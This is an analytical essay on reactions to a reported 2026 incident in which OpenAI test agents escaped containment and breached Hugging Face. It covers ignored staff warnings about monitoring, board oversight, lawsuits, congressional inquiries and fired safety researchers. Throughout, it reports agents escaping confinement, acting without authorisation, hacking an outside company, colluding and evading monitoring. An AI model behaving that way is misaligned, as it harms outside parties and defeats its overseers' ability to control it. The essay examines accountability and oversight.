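Kokotajlo, Brundage and Adler had all left OpenAI more than a year before its agents first got online without permission in May 2026, so they could not have seen first-hand how the company monitored the tests that led to the breach. Kokotajlo seems to allow for this in his comment. In the version by 凤凰网, he says only that OpenAI's security *seems* very poor, but the translation by 杨 leaves out that qualification.

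Even employees see only part of what executives do. In August 2024 Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that it felt as if Altman and Brockman had been "consolidating power" since the board fired and rehired Altman in November 2023. He added that he had no access to what went on behind the scenes, although he still worked at OpenAI for the first months of that period.

Former staff know how OpenAI's leaders treated objections while they worked there. That experience remains relevant because Altman and Brockman still run the company, but it becomes less reliable as the staff and testing methods change. Kokotajlo told Fortune that nearly half of the employees who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had already left. Former staff may still hear from friends at the company, but these accounts are second-hand and tend to come from colleagues who share their worries.

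DePue left OpenAI in April, so he might have been there when the two employees wrote, but not for the agents' first escapes. Robinson is much better placed to know what happened. According to 新智元, he was still recruiting an editor for safety transparency on September 10, so he worked at OpenAI throughout the breach and its aftermath.

His job gave him a good view of how the company prepared for launches, including how much time it left for safety work. He may have seen less of the research tests, because a prototype that OpenAI did not intend to launch would not have needed a launch report. His remark about colleagues from high-risk industries covers only the people he met, and OpenAI may employ others.

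Some readers questioned the motives of people who resign and then speak out. The Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 collected several such replies to Robinson in *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026). One person proposed that anyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience should disclose how many shares they own and how many they have sold. Another joked that Robinson had earned enough from AI to criticise it freely.

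It would help if former employees who criticize OpenAI disclosed whether they still hold shares, but this would not show whether the company monitored its tests properly. Those who still hold shares lose money if their criticism hurts OpenAI, which makes the criticism more credible. Those who have sold them can be candid without that financial risk, but they can also exaggerate.

Selection is a bigger problem, since employees who are satisfied with OpenAI's caution have less reason to resign over it or publish an essay. The five critics are therefore a poor guide to opinion among everyone who has worked there. The five have not always been hostile, either. In his farewell post, *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, Brundage still advised most people who had the chance to work at OpenAI to take it. By March 2025 he was sharper, accusing the company of "rewriting history" about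 its 2019 launch of the GPT-2 model (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*).

### Hindsight and the warnings of 2024

After an accident, journalists look for people who warned about it, and in a large company they will usually find some. How much such a warning reveals depends on how often employees send similar ones when nothing goes wrong. If staff object to twenty tests in a year and one ends in a break-in, newspapers will print the warning about that test, although the executives may have had no obvious reason to treat it differently from the other nineteen.

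If Brundage is right that unheeded warnings come before almost every AI incident, the report's central claim is easier to believe but less useful for identifying what was unusual in OpenAI's conduct. An investigator would still need to know whether the warnings were specific, whether they reached someone who could act on them, and what following them would have required.

OpenAI has faced a similar complaint before. In 2024, employees told The Washington Post that the company had compressed safety tests of GPT-4 Omni (GPT-4o) into a single week to meet a May launch date. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* summarises the dispute. OpenAI had sent invitations to a launch party before the tests began, and one anonymous source said, "We basically failed at the process." A spokeswoman denied that OpenAI had cut corners but admitted the launch had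 been stressful. A member of the testing team said staff had completed all the tests on a compressed schedule, and that the company was rethinking its approach.

No catastrophe of the kind those tests look for followed the launch, but that does not prove a week of testing was enough, because OpenAI may have been lucky. The company's promise to rethink the process is harder to explain away, since two employees later described executives again putting a release date ahead of concerns about testing.

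PBS's *Current, former OpenAI employees warn company not doing enough* describes a broader appeal from June 2024, an open letter in which current and former OpenAI employees asked AI companies for more transparency and stronger protection for whistleblowers. OpenAI had recently disbanded its team on long-term risks after both of the team's leaders resigned. Fortune later quoted one of them, Jan Leike, as writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

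The signatories listed losing control of autonomous AI systems among the dangers. Bobby Allyn, a technology reporter who discussed the letter on PBS, called that a hypothetical risk and pointed to deepfakes as a real one. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found the safety argument "a bit tedious" at a time when the harms of language models had been more funny than terrifying. Both judgements were reasonable descriptions of what AI had done when they were made, but they look worse after July 2026. The signatories had identified a broad kind of danger without predicting when it would appear or how a model would escape.

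The two employees' emails hold up better in hindsight than the letter does. They concerned a specific weakness in tests that OpenAI was already running, and they reached executives who had the authority to change those tests. The remedy was also feasible, since OpenAI already used monitoring software on many of its large training runs. It is not known how many other warnings the same executives received that spring, or how many of those came to nothing.

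## Safety researchers and campaigners

Outside OpenAI, people who work on AI safety asked who should be held responsible for the executives' decision. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, asked what the board had known. Gary Marcus called for new management and predicted heavy damages in court, and Nat Purser argued that OpenAI could not govern itself. All three accepted the report's account of the emails, and no outside researcher seems to have publicly disputed it or defended the executives.

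### What the board's safety committee knew

Calvin said that either nobody told the board's Safety and Security Committee about the employees' warnings, or somebody did and the committee failed to act.

Calvin had raised a similar question in early September, before the report, in Not For Private Gain's *Update* (2026), which assessed whether OpenAI was keeping its promises to state authorities. Calvin signed it with a colleague at Encode and three lawyers from the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST). They wrote that they did not know whether the committee had heard about earlier failures to contain OpenAI's models. The question became more pressing when the Times reported that warnings had reached top executives.

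The promises date from October 2025, when OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public mission in its charter. The nonprofit kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI is headquartered, and Delaware, where the nonprofit is incorporated, each obtained commitments before agreeing not to object to the change.

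Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the company's directors may consider only the mission when deciding on safety and security, not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". A committee of the nonprofit oversees how the whole enterprise develops and deploys models. A contract gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can also require protective measures, up to halting a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.

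The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board but not on the company's. He may attend the company board's meetings, and he receives the information its directors regularly get and anything else they receive about AI safety and security. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists similar commitments and calls the committee "a critical decision maker".

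Under these terms, directors could have cited a release date in reply to the two employees, as the executives reportedly did, only if they believed that a prompt release served the mission. But the rule binds directors, and the report describes a decision by executives. According to Not For Private Gain, Sam Altman is the only manager on the company's board, and OpenAI employees told the reporters that he was not deeply involved in security decisions.

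The dilemma leaves out several possibilities. The committee might have heard that monitoring did not cover every test, but not that employees had objected. It might have asked for changes that executives never made, or for changes on other teams that the two employees knew nothing about. It might also have considered the warning and decided, perhaps reasonably, that the tests could continue. Calvin could call that last case a failure to act, but whether it was one depends on what the committee knew at the time.

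OpenAI may have kept its promise about information even if nobody told the committee. Kolter is entitled to what reaches the company's board, so the agreement gave him no right to see the emails if executives kept them to themselves. It does not require executives to pass employees' warnings upwards. In that case, the fault would lie partly in the arrangement the attorneys general accepted. The committee would also bear some blame, since it is supposed to oversee safety practices and could have asked how staff monitored their tests.

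The committee probably had the power to intervene. Its authority to stop a release would not have helped with IM1, a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. But the committee's remit includes model development, and better monitoring would count as a protective measure. It is less clear whether executives needed its approval to continue a particular test. OpenAI has not published the contract or explained which decisions it treats as safety and security matters.

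Kolter testified in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. He said its requests for more information had delayed other models, and that it had met no resistance. The testimony weakens a criticism by Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen, who told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the company. But a committee can anticipate a delayed release more easily than an argument between staff and executives over a test.

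Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employed anyone specifically to help the committee, whose members are part-time directors. Calvin had worried about this from the start, and in a profile of Kolter carried by SecurityWeek he was "cautiously optimistic" about the committee, particularly if it could hire staff. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in the Musk case that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a grantmaking organisation. With so little help, the committee would have struggled to learn of the emails unless an executive brought them up, so it seems more likely that nobody told it than that it knew and did nothing.

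OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing what the committee heard and when. In July OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that the committee was overseeing the company's review of the breach, so the committee was supervising an inquiry into events for which it might share responsibility.

### Marcus and the Ford Pinto

Marcus wrote that OpenAI's management should be replaced and that the board, which he expected to do nothing, should be liable if it failed to act. He predicted that if someone sued over harm from the agents, the Times report's headline would be "Exhibit One" and punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation to punish the defendant, "will be high". He compared the case to the Ford Pinto scandal.

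The Pinto was a small car of the 1970s whose fuel tank could rupture and catch fire in a rear-end collision. Ford's crash tests had revealed the weakness before the car went on sale, and the company could have reduced the danger for a few dollars a car. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company*, a California jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages to a boy who had been severely burned. The judge cut that to $3.5 million, which an appeals court upheld in 1981.

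To win a negligence case, a claimant must generally show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused them harm. What counts as reasonable depends partly on which dangers a careful person would have foreseen. A warning in the company's own emails can show that it knew of the danger, where the claimant would otherwise have to argue that it should have known. The claimant still has to prove that the neglected precaution would have prevented the harm.

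A claimant could establish without the report that OpenAI had some prior knowledge. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) emphasised in August that, by OpenAI's own account, the company had seen models escaping in late May and let the evaluation run. An earlier blog post by Zvi Mowshowitz, *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, pieced together a timeline mostly from Reuters' reporting. It listed months of previous escapes and warnings, and described the breach as "a total lack of oversight".

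The emails could matter more for punitive damages. California allows these only if the claimant proves malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. Malice can include a conscious disregard for other people's safety. To win punitive damages from a company for an employee's conduct, the claimant must generally also show that a director, an officer or a senior manager took part in it, approved it or knew enough in advance. On-call responders let a suspicious test continue in June, but the two employees' emails reportedly reached top executives, who replied.

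Marcus was probably wrong about the exhibit, because a court would not normally accept a newspaper headline as proof of what happened inside OpenAI. A claimant would ask the court to order the company to hand over the emails themselves, which would also show their dates and recipients.

The Pinto comparison works best on the companies' reasons for accepting a risk. Ford left out an available precaution to save money and keep to its plans. OpenAI already ran monitoring software on many of its large training runs, and its executives reportedly based their decision on a release date.

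The comparison with the Ford Pinto is weaker on what each company knew. Ford's tests had shown how the car could fail and who would get hurt. As far as the public knows, the OpenAI employees complained that monitoring was inadequate but didn't predict that agents would break into another company. An OpenAI executive could more easily have believed that the test environment would hold than a Ford engineer could have believed that the fuel tank would. The injuries also differ, since nobody is known to have suffered physical harm in the Hugging Face breach, and California courts are reluctant to award negligence damages for purely financial losses. Even in the Pinto case, where people were physically hurt, the award shrank by 97% before Ford paid it.

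Some critics would make liability depend less on what a company knew. An essay in Tech Policy Press, written before the report, proposed treating advanced AI as an "ultrahazardous" activity, a category courts apply to work such as blasting with explosives. Whoever tested or used a model would then be liable for the harm it caused, however careful they had been. A victim would not need to prove that anyone had been warned, though evidence of a warning might still help to justify punitive damages.

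Holding the board liable would be harder than Marcus implied. Under Delaware law, OpenAI's directors are personally liable for poor oversight only if they acted in bad faith. That means they either made no real effort to set up a system for hearing about serious risks, or had one and knowingly ignored the warnings they received through it. These alternatives closely match Calvin's dilemma, but a court would require much stronger evidence for either.

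*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) is closer to the board's position than the Pinto case. Delaware's supreme court allowed a shareholder to sue the directors of Blue Bell Creameries after contaminated ice cream killed three people. Managers had received reports of contamination, but the board allegedly had no system for learning about food safety problems. OpenAI's directors could reply that they have a safety committee. A claimant would then have to show that the committee existed in name only, and the lack of staff would matter.

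### The lawsuits over the breach

LASST sued OpenAI in San Francisco on September 29, the day the report appeared. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) covered the suit about an hour and a half after Freedman, one of the Times reporters, posted the report. The suit was almost certainly not a response to the report, because LASST's lawyers would have written their complaint by then. Two more suits followed in November.

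| Plaintiff and date, in 2026 | Defendants | Legal basis in California | What the plaintiff wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| LASST, September 29 | OpenAI | Unfair competition law, relying on the computer crime law | A ban on unauthorised access to computers; legal fees |
| Four nonprofits, November 12 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business | Unfair competition law | A halt to developing or deploying new AI models |
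| California's attorney general, mid-November | OpenAI | Unfair competition and public nuisance law | An injunction, an end to the nuisance and civil penalties |

Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains LASST's case. LASST alleges that OpenAI, through its agents, broke a California law against knowingly accessing a computer system without permission or causing someone else to do so. It also relies on a state law, in force since January, that bars developers from arguing in their defence that their AI caused the harm autonomously.

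LASST would still have to prove that OpenAI acted *knowingly*. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* summarises LASST's claim that the company knew hundreds of agents were running amok without proper safeguards. The two emails would help LASST only a little, because an executive can know that monitoring is weak without knowing that agents are entering other people's computers. What OpenAI's staff saw the agents do in May and June is better evidence.

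LASST was not the victim of the hack, so it had to show its own injury. It argues that its staff spent dozens of hours briefing regulators and the public about the breach instead of working on other projects. California's supreme court accepted a similar injury in 2023, in a doctors' association's lawsuit against the insurer Aetna. Tyler Whitmer, LASST's founder, said the group sued because Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, had not. Whitmer attributed Hugging Face's inaction to "structural reasons". Drew Pusateri, the OpenAI spokesperson who responded to the Times report, called the breach serious and the lawsuit "completely without merit".

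The November 12 suit is much broader. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs want a judge to stop five companies from developing or deploying new models. Whitmer, who signed the September assessment with Calvin, is also a lawyer on this case, so the campaigners' legal actions come partly from the same small group of people. The opening of *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (Irreplaceable Education Fund, 2026) cites The New York Times, but for its September 23 article about the agents' other hacking attempts.

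California's case, which Farrell (2026) covered on November 16 in *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California*, comes closest to the report's central claim. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had chosen to test dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Bonta blames a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", and says OpenAI continued testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak.

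Those allegations are close to a summary of the report, but Bonta's introduction mentions neither the article nor the two emails. It draws on OpenAI's admissions and Bonta's own investigation. According to Bonta, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta also accuses the company of answering subpoenas with little more than public information, its own blog posts and redacted messages. If the case goes ahead, Bonta's lawyers could seek the emails even if they first learned of them from the newspaper.

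Bonta's office also negotiated the 2025 agreement with OpenAI, but the complaint's title page lists only unfair competition and public nuisance law. Bonta may have chosen claims that are easier to prove than a breach of the agreement, which might require the state to show what directors considered when they made a decision. A nuisance case can focus on the danger to the public.

None of the three suits seeks the punitive damages Marcus predicted. Private plaintiffs cannot obtain damages under California's unfair competition law, and the civil penalties Bonta wants would go to the public. Hugging Face could sue under the computer crime law itself, which lets the owner of a hacked system seek compensation and, for wilful violations, punitive damages. So far it has worked with OpenAI on the aftermath.

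### Whether AI companies can govern themselves

Purser argued that OpenAI's lack of organisational integrity rules out self-governance, in which a company writes and enforces its own safety rules. Outsiders can see little of what happens during a test, so they depend on the company to follow its rules even when that is against its interests. If executives put a release date ahead of employees' concerns, and outsiders don't learn of it until a newspaper obtains the emails, a published safety policy offers the public little protection.

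Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has argued for trusting the companies. In Marcus's paraphrase, Huang tells the public that he knows these companies and they won't ship a product if there is a problem. Huang may have put it more carefully, since Marcus was attacking the argument. Marcus criticized it before the report, in *OpenAI's security fiasco explodes* (September 25, 2026), and again afterward, when he wrote that Huang "looks like a fool".

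Huang's argument is more reasonable than Marcus allows. Developers know their models better than any regulator does, and they can lose customers and face lawsuits if a product is dangerous. OpenAI had just held back GPT-6.1 Astra, and Kolter's testimony shows that its board committee had delayed models before any public accident. Huang has a reason to defend AI developers because Nvidia earns enormous sums from them, but that does not make his argument wrong.

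The argument's weakness is that the agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. A company that refuses to ship any unsafe model can still let one harm outsiders before release. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, made a related point in Fortune (2026) in July, before the report. She called companies' internal use of unreleased models a blind spot in public policy, and noted that no existing policy on frontier-model risks would have required anyone to tell the public, or even a government body, about the breach.

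Purser's conclusion still goes further than the emails alone support. Two ignored warnings might reflect a bad decision by a few people at a company whose managers are generally honest. The evidence for a wider problem comes from the other staff concerns in the report. Bonta's accusation that the company obstructed the investigation would, if true, support Purser more directly, because a company that hides its failures from regulators cannot expect them to trust what it says.

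The federal government still largely leaves AI companies to police themselves on safety. Swenson writes that President Trump has encouraged this, though he has said he is open to more guardrails. California's SB 53 requires companies to publish safety rules and lets the state penalise them for breaking those rules. But each company still writes its own rules, and what it chooses to include can matter as much as the penalty.

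OpenAI has two sets of safety rules. Its older Preparedness Framework is voluntary and covers models that staff use internally. Calvin told Fortune (2026) in July that the model behind the breach seemed to have reached the framework's "critical" level. OpenAI had promised to have safeguards in place before continuing to develop a model at that level. In May 2026 OpenAI published a narrower Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53. According to Not For Private Gain, the newer framework applies largely to models that OpenAI releases to customers. California can therefore penalise OpenAI for breaking the weaker set of rules, which offers little protection against a badly monitored test of an unreleased model.

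## Lawmakers and the dismissal of OpenAI safety researchers

Members of Congress had been questioning OpenAI for eight weeks when the report appeared. The two employees' emails were not yet public, so lawmakers had asked how the agents escaped and what else the company had failed to disclose. On October 1, two days after the report, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, and lawmakers began to ask how the company treated people who raised concerns as well. Twenty House Democrats raised both subjects in a letter at the end of October. Their letter is the only known official response that addresses the report's central claim.

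### What Congress had already asked

Lawmakers first asked OpenAI for information on August 3, when the Republican chair and the senior Democrat of a House subcommittee on cybersecurity requested a briefing, according to House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident* (2026). They wanted to know how the models had got around OpenAI's safeguards and why nobody had spotted the activity sooner. A week later Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, led 28 members of Congress in demanding a fuller account. They complained in a letter, quoted in Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Demand for Information From Open AI About Security Incident* (2026), that OpenAI had not yet released the relevant logs of what its agents did.

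OpenAI replied on August 31. According to a follow-up letter from Rep. Greg Casar's office, the company pointed to material it had already made public, including its Black Hat talk, its blog post and the assessments by METR and Redwood Research. Casar called the company's unwillingness to provide what members had requested "deeply concerning", and his office set a new deadline of September 15.

Richard Blumenthal (2026), a Democratic senator from Connecticut, sent Altman seven much more detailed questions on September 9. He asked for a list of every incident in which agents had escaped containment and acted without authorisation, and cited an OpenAI staff member quoted in Time magazine as saying that internally such incidents "have been happening for a while". He also asked how the company had overlooked nearly 20,000 messages that its agents posted on public websites, and why METR and Redwood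 had received data from only a limited period.

Two of Blumenthal's questions were about GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released on September 3 while disclosing that it was "less monitorable". Safety researchers had warned that technical changes in Astra could make abuse harder to detect. Blumenthal asked what OpenAI had done to assess that risk, and why it had released such a model weeks after agents were caught evading the company's safeguards.

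He also asked when the board's Safety and Security Committee had learned of the breaches, and whether the company had rejected any of the committee's recommendations. After the report was published, Nathan Calvin asked similar questions about the employees' warning.

OpenAI had until September 24 to answer Blumenthal's questions, and neither side appears to have published a reply. He asked what the agents had done and how the company and its committee had responded. He did not ask about warnings from staff, so even a complete reply could have omitted the two emails.

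Two more senators pressed Altman on September 10. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) reports that Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who leads a Senate subcommittee responsible for disaster management, opened an investigation into the Hugging Face breach and other cases of models going rogue. Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, called on OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to the information needed to assess its models.

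In response to both senators, OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said the company had investigated extensively and published a detailed report. He called the breach a warning about the risks of more capable AI but did not say, in the remarks ABC News carried, whether the agencies would get their access. Casar had received a similar answer. OpenAI's published account is unusually detailed about the breach, but Casar's group had asked for the logs, which would have let them check the account. Blumenthal and Hawley were also asking about other incidents.

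### The dismissals

The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on October 1. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the three employees as Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, researchers who had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and Jasmine Wang, a program manager on the safety team. OpenAI said it dismissed them because they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

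No published evidence links Korbak, Balesni or Wang to the September 29 report. The Times did not name the employees behind the emails, and OpenAI has not publicly accused any of the three of talking to the Times's reporters. The press leak they have denied concerns an earlier article about Astra that the technology news site The Information published on September 1.

OpenAI has not disclosed its specific reasons for the dismissals. All three gave their own versions on social media on October 8.

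| Former employee | Relevant work | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | Technical contact for METR's investigation of the breach | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Mikita Balesni | The breach investigation; a commitment across companies to keep AI reasoning open to monitoring | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
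| Jasmine Wang | Program management on the safety team | She had accessed an executive's email | She once needed the access for recruiting, and the IT department had not removed it when she asked |

The three also published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety leadership. They wrote that their abrupt removal had left colleagues "afraid to speak", and they worried that the company would use it to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors less access. They urged OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside auditors and to preserve people's ability to monitor its models.

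OpenAI said it agreed with those recommendations. A research leader had already told staff in a memo, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns," according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The company told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. In an October 9 public statement, covered in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI attributed the dismissals to a breach of trust and said they "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

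News reports have since supplied some details that OpenAI left out. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) summarises a report that the company suspected the researchers of leaking model designs to an outside expert over Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The chats were with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood. OpenAI reportedly checked the employees' personal phones and found that they had set the messages to disappear.

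Disappearing messages would worry any company that feared losing its designs, but cautious people also use them for ordinary conversations. Once the messages are gone, neither OpenAI nor the researchers can easily show whether they contained secrets. Wang's case is different because she does not dispute that she had access to the inbox, only that it was her fault. Most employers would treat opening an executive's email as serious, but dismissal would be harsh if she did so because of the company's mistake.

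Korbak's case bears most directly on how OpenAI handles outside scrutiny. If OpenAI dismissed him for what he told METR, it punished its own contact for his dealings with the investigators it had assigned to him. OpenAI's remark to NPR suggests that it objected partly to his contact with evaluators, but the company may have meant a particular disclosure that went beyond what he was allowed to share.

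In his September letter, Blumenthal cited a public post by Korbak as his source for OpenAI's disclosure that Astra was less monitorable. Korbak lost his job three weeks later. This does not show that OpenAI objected to the post, which concerned something the company had itself disclosed.

Supporters reacted before the three researchers had given their side. Casar wrote on October 1, "This looks like they're firing whistleblowers," and promised to demand an explanation. A campaigner quoted in Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* (2026) accused Altman of "firing the very people hired to keep us safe" and called for slower development. A whistleblower discloses suspected wrongdoing or danger, but the three have mostly defended their outside contacts as part of their jobs. If they are right, their work was authorised, which is a good defence against OpenAI's charge but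 makes "whistleblower" a less accurate description.

The dismissals still matter to the dispute over the emails. Two days earlier, Pusateri had answered the report by saying that OpenAI had internal channels for raising problems. Those channels work only if employees believe they are safe to use, and Wang told remaining employees that anyone who raised concerns "could be next". Even if OpenAI had good grounds for all three dismissals, its refusal to explain them leaves other employees to guess what they could be dismissed for saying.

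### The argument against self-policing

In late September, OpenAI president Greg Brockman signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of four safety commitments by AI companies, including one to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", which leaves enforcement to the companies.

In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch 2026), a Fortune essay of October 12, Karl Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah argued that the dismissals had exposed the weakness of this voluntary arrangement. Their experience includes working inside a leading AI lab and helping AI whistleblowers. They pointed out that OpenAI had promised to share information with evaluators and two days later reportedly fired people for allegedly doing so. They argued more generally that a company under a voluntary regime reveals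 what suits it and hides the rest.

They supported this with OpenAI's record. The company had admitted its part in the Hugging Face breach only after Hugging Face disclosed the breach, and had kept quiet about at least one other incident for weeks until outside investigators found it. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability", and two days later the company released Astra. OpenAI had also failed to monitor the reasoning of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, even after catching agents breaking out of confinement to collude.

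The Hugging Face breach is a weaker example. OpenAI says it went public a day after learning that its models were behind the breach, and if that is true, the delay came from poor detection, not secrecy. The German wiki is a stronger example, since OpenAI had apparently known about the activity there for months. The failure to monitor the agents' reasoning is also a stronger example, and it matches what the two employees had reportedly complained about.

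The dismissals are harder to interpret. An evaluator with legal powers would also receive confidential material under rules about who may share it, and a company could still dismiss an employee who broke those rules. The essay's account of the individual cases relies on the researchers, including Wang's statement that she opened the executive's email by accident and reported it within minutes. If OpenAI is right about repeated violations, the case is weak evidence of its attitude to auditors.

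However, outsiders can't check whether OpenAI is right, which is the essay's most persuasive point. OpenAI wrote the rules on sensitive information, investigated the alleged violations and decided what to publish. It may have good reasons for discretion, such as protecting its designs or avoiding a lawsuit from the researchers it dismissed. But those reasons would also apply if the dismissals were unjust, so the public can't infer from its silence whether they were fair. An outside body with access to the evidence could settle the matter without publishing secrets.

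OpenAI does not appear to have answered the essay. It had earlier denied firing anyone for raising concerns and said it remained committed to outside evaluators. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its relationship with METR, but in November it named METR among its embedded assessors. Part of Koch's objection still applies, because OpenAI has the right to redact the assessors' findings.

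### The House Democrats' letter

Casar followed up his October 1 promise with a letter to Altman dated October 29. He and 19 other House Democrats signed the letter, which included 11 sets of questions. Constantin (2026), in *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers*, reports that they wanted answers by November 13. They asked what Korbak, Balesni and Wang had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. They wanted Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information.

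The lawmakers cited The New York Times for the two employees' warning and the executives' answer about shipping models on time, so they provide no independent evidence that the exchange took place. They added that OpenAI's August 31 reply to Casar's first letter had not mentioned any such warnings.

How serious that omission is depends on what Casar asked. If he asked directly about internal warnings, OpenAI concealed something important by leaving out two emails to top executives. If he asked only about the breach and its technical causes, OpenAI's lawyers could reasonably have limited the answer to those. The reply mostly cited public documents, so OpenAI may have left out both the emails and the logs because it had decided to tell Congress little that was new.

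The lawmakers also asked OpenAI to keep its pause on its most capable models in place until independent oversight existed. According to Constantin, they described a pause in training, testing and tool use. They almost certainly meant the pause that began after an agent escaped on September 20, since it covered both training and evaluation, while the August pause applied to one form of training for models that OpenAI meant to release. But the September pause had ended on October 1, four weeks before the letter, so OpenAI would have had to start a new one to meet the demand. The lawmakers may not have known this, because OpenAI's fullest account of its new safeguards did not appear until November 18.

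A new pause on those terms could last a long time, because the oversight that would end it does not exist yet. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, announced a bill that would impose a similar pause, and Casar agreed to sponsor it in the House. The bill would pause the development of advanced AI until a federal regulator had established safety rules, and would ban "superintelligent" systems.

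Neither side appears to have published OpenAI's answers to the 11 sets of questions. The signatories belong to the minority party in the House and cannot compel a company to reply. Hawley chairs a subcommittee, which gives him more influence. But his investigation began before the report, and he is not known to have extended it to the employees' emails.

### What the law protects

American employers can generally dismiss staff for any reason the law does not forbid, so an employee who reports a danger depends on specific legal protections. In *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026), Charlie Bullock, a senior policy director at the research organisation LawAI, said that California law protects people who disclose information to the government, to law enforcement or inside their own company. He knew of no law that protects them when they go to the press or a private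 organisation.

California's general whistleblower law covers employees who reasonably believe they are reporting a violation of the law. SB 53, the state's law on frontier AI, also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a "catastrophic risk", even if the company has broken no law. The risk must be of an incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It must also involve certain kinds of AI behaviour, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or escaping the developer's control.

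SB 53 protects reports made to someone with authority over the employee or with the power to correct the problem, so an employee who emails an executive about unmonitored tests has chosen a recipient the law recognises. The two employees in the report might not meet its other conditions. They would have needed a job the law covers and reasonable cause to believe either that weak monitoring created a danger on the scale the law requires, or that OpenAI was breaking its published safety rules, which apply largely to models it releases. The emails may also predate SB 53, which took effect in January 2026.

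The law would also have given them little help with their complaint that executives ignored them, because a ban on retaliation does not require managers to act on a warning. There is no report that OpenAI punished them for writing.

SB 53 partly addresses this through a separate reporting channel. Large developers must let covered employees report dangers anonymously, update them monthly on any investigation, and share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. A warning sent through this channel should reach OpenAI's directors, including the chair of the Safety and Security Committee, within about three months, whereas an executive could keep an ordinary email to himself. Three months is too slow for a test already under way, but it would have been soon enough for a general complaint about monitoring practices made well before the breach.

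An employee who talks to a newspaper is in a much weaker position. On Bullock's reading, OpenAI could dismiss the workers who described the emails to The New York Times. They would keep any protection they had earned by writing to executives, but the company could argue that it had dismissed them for speaking to the press. If an employee showed that writing to executives contributed to the dismissal, California would require the company to prove its argument by clear and convincing evidence.

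The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Republican senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025, would protect AI workers across the country, including contractors, when they report to a supervisor, a regulator or a member of Congress. It would not protect disclosures to a newspaper. The bill would cover a company's failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, without SB 53's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion, so it fits the two employees' complaint much more closely. A worker who suffered retaliation could seek reinstatement and double back pay, and an employment contract could not waive those rights.

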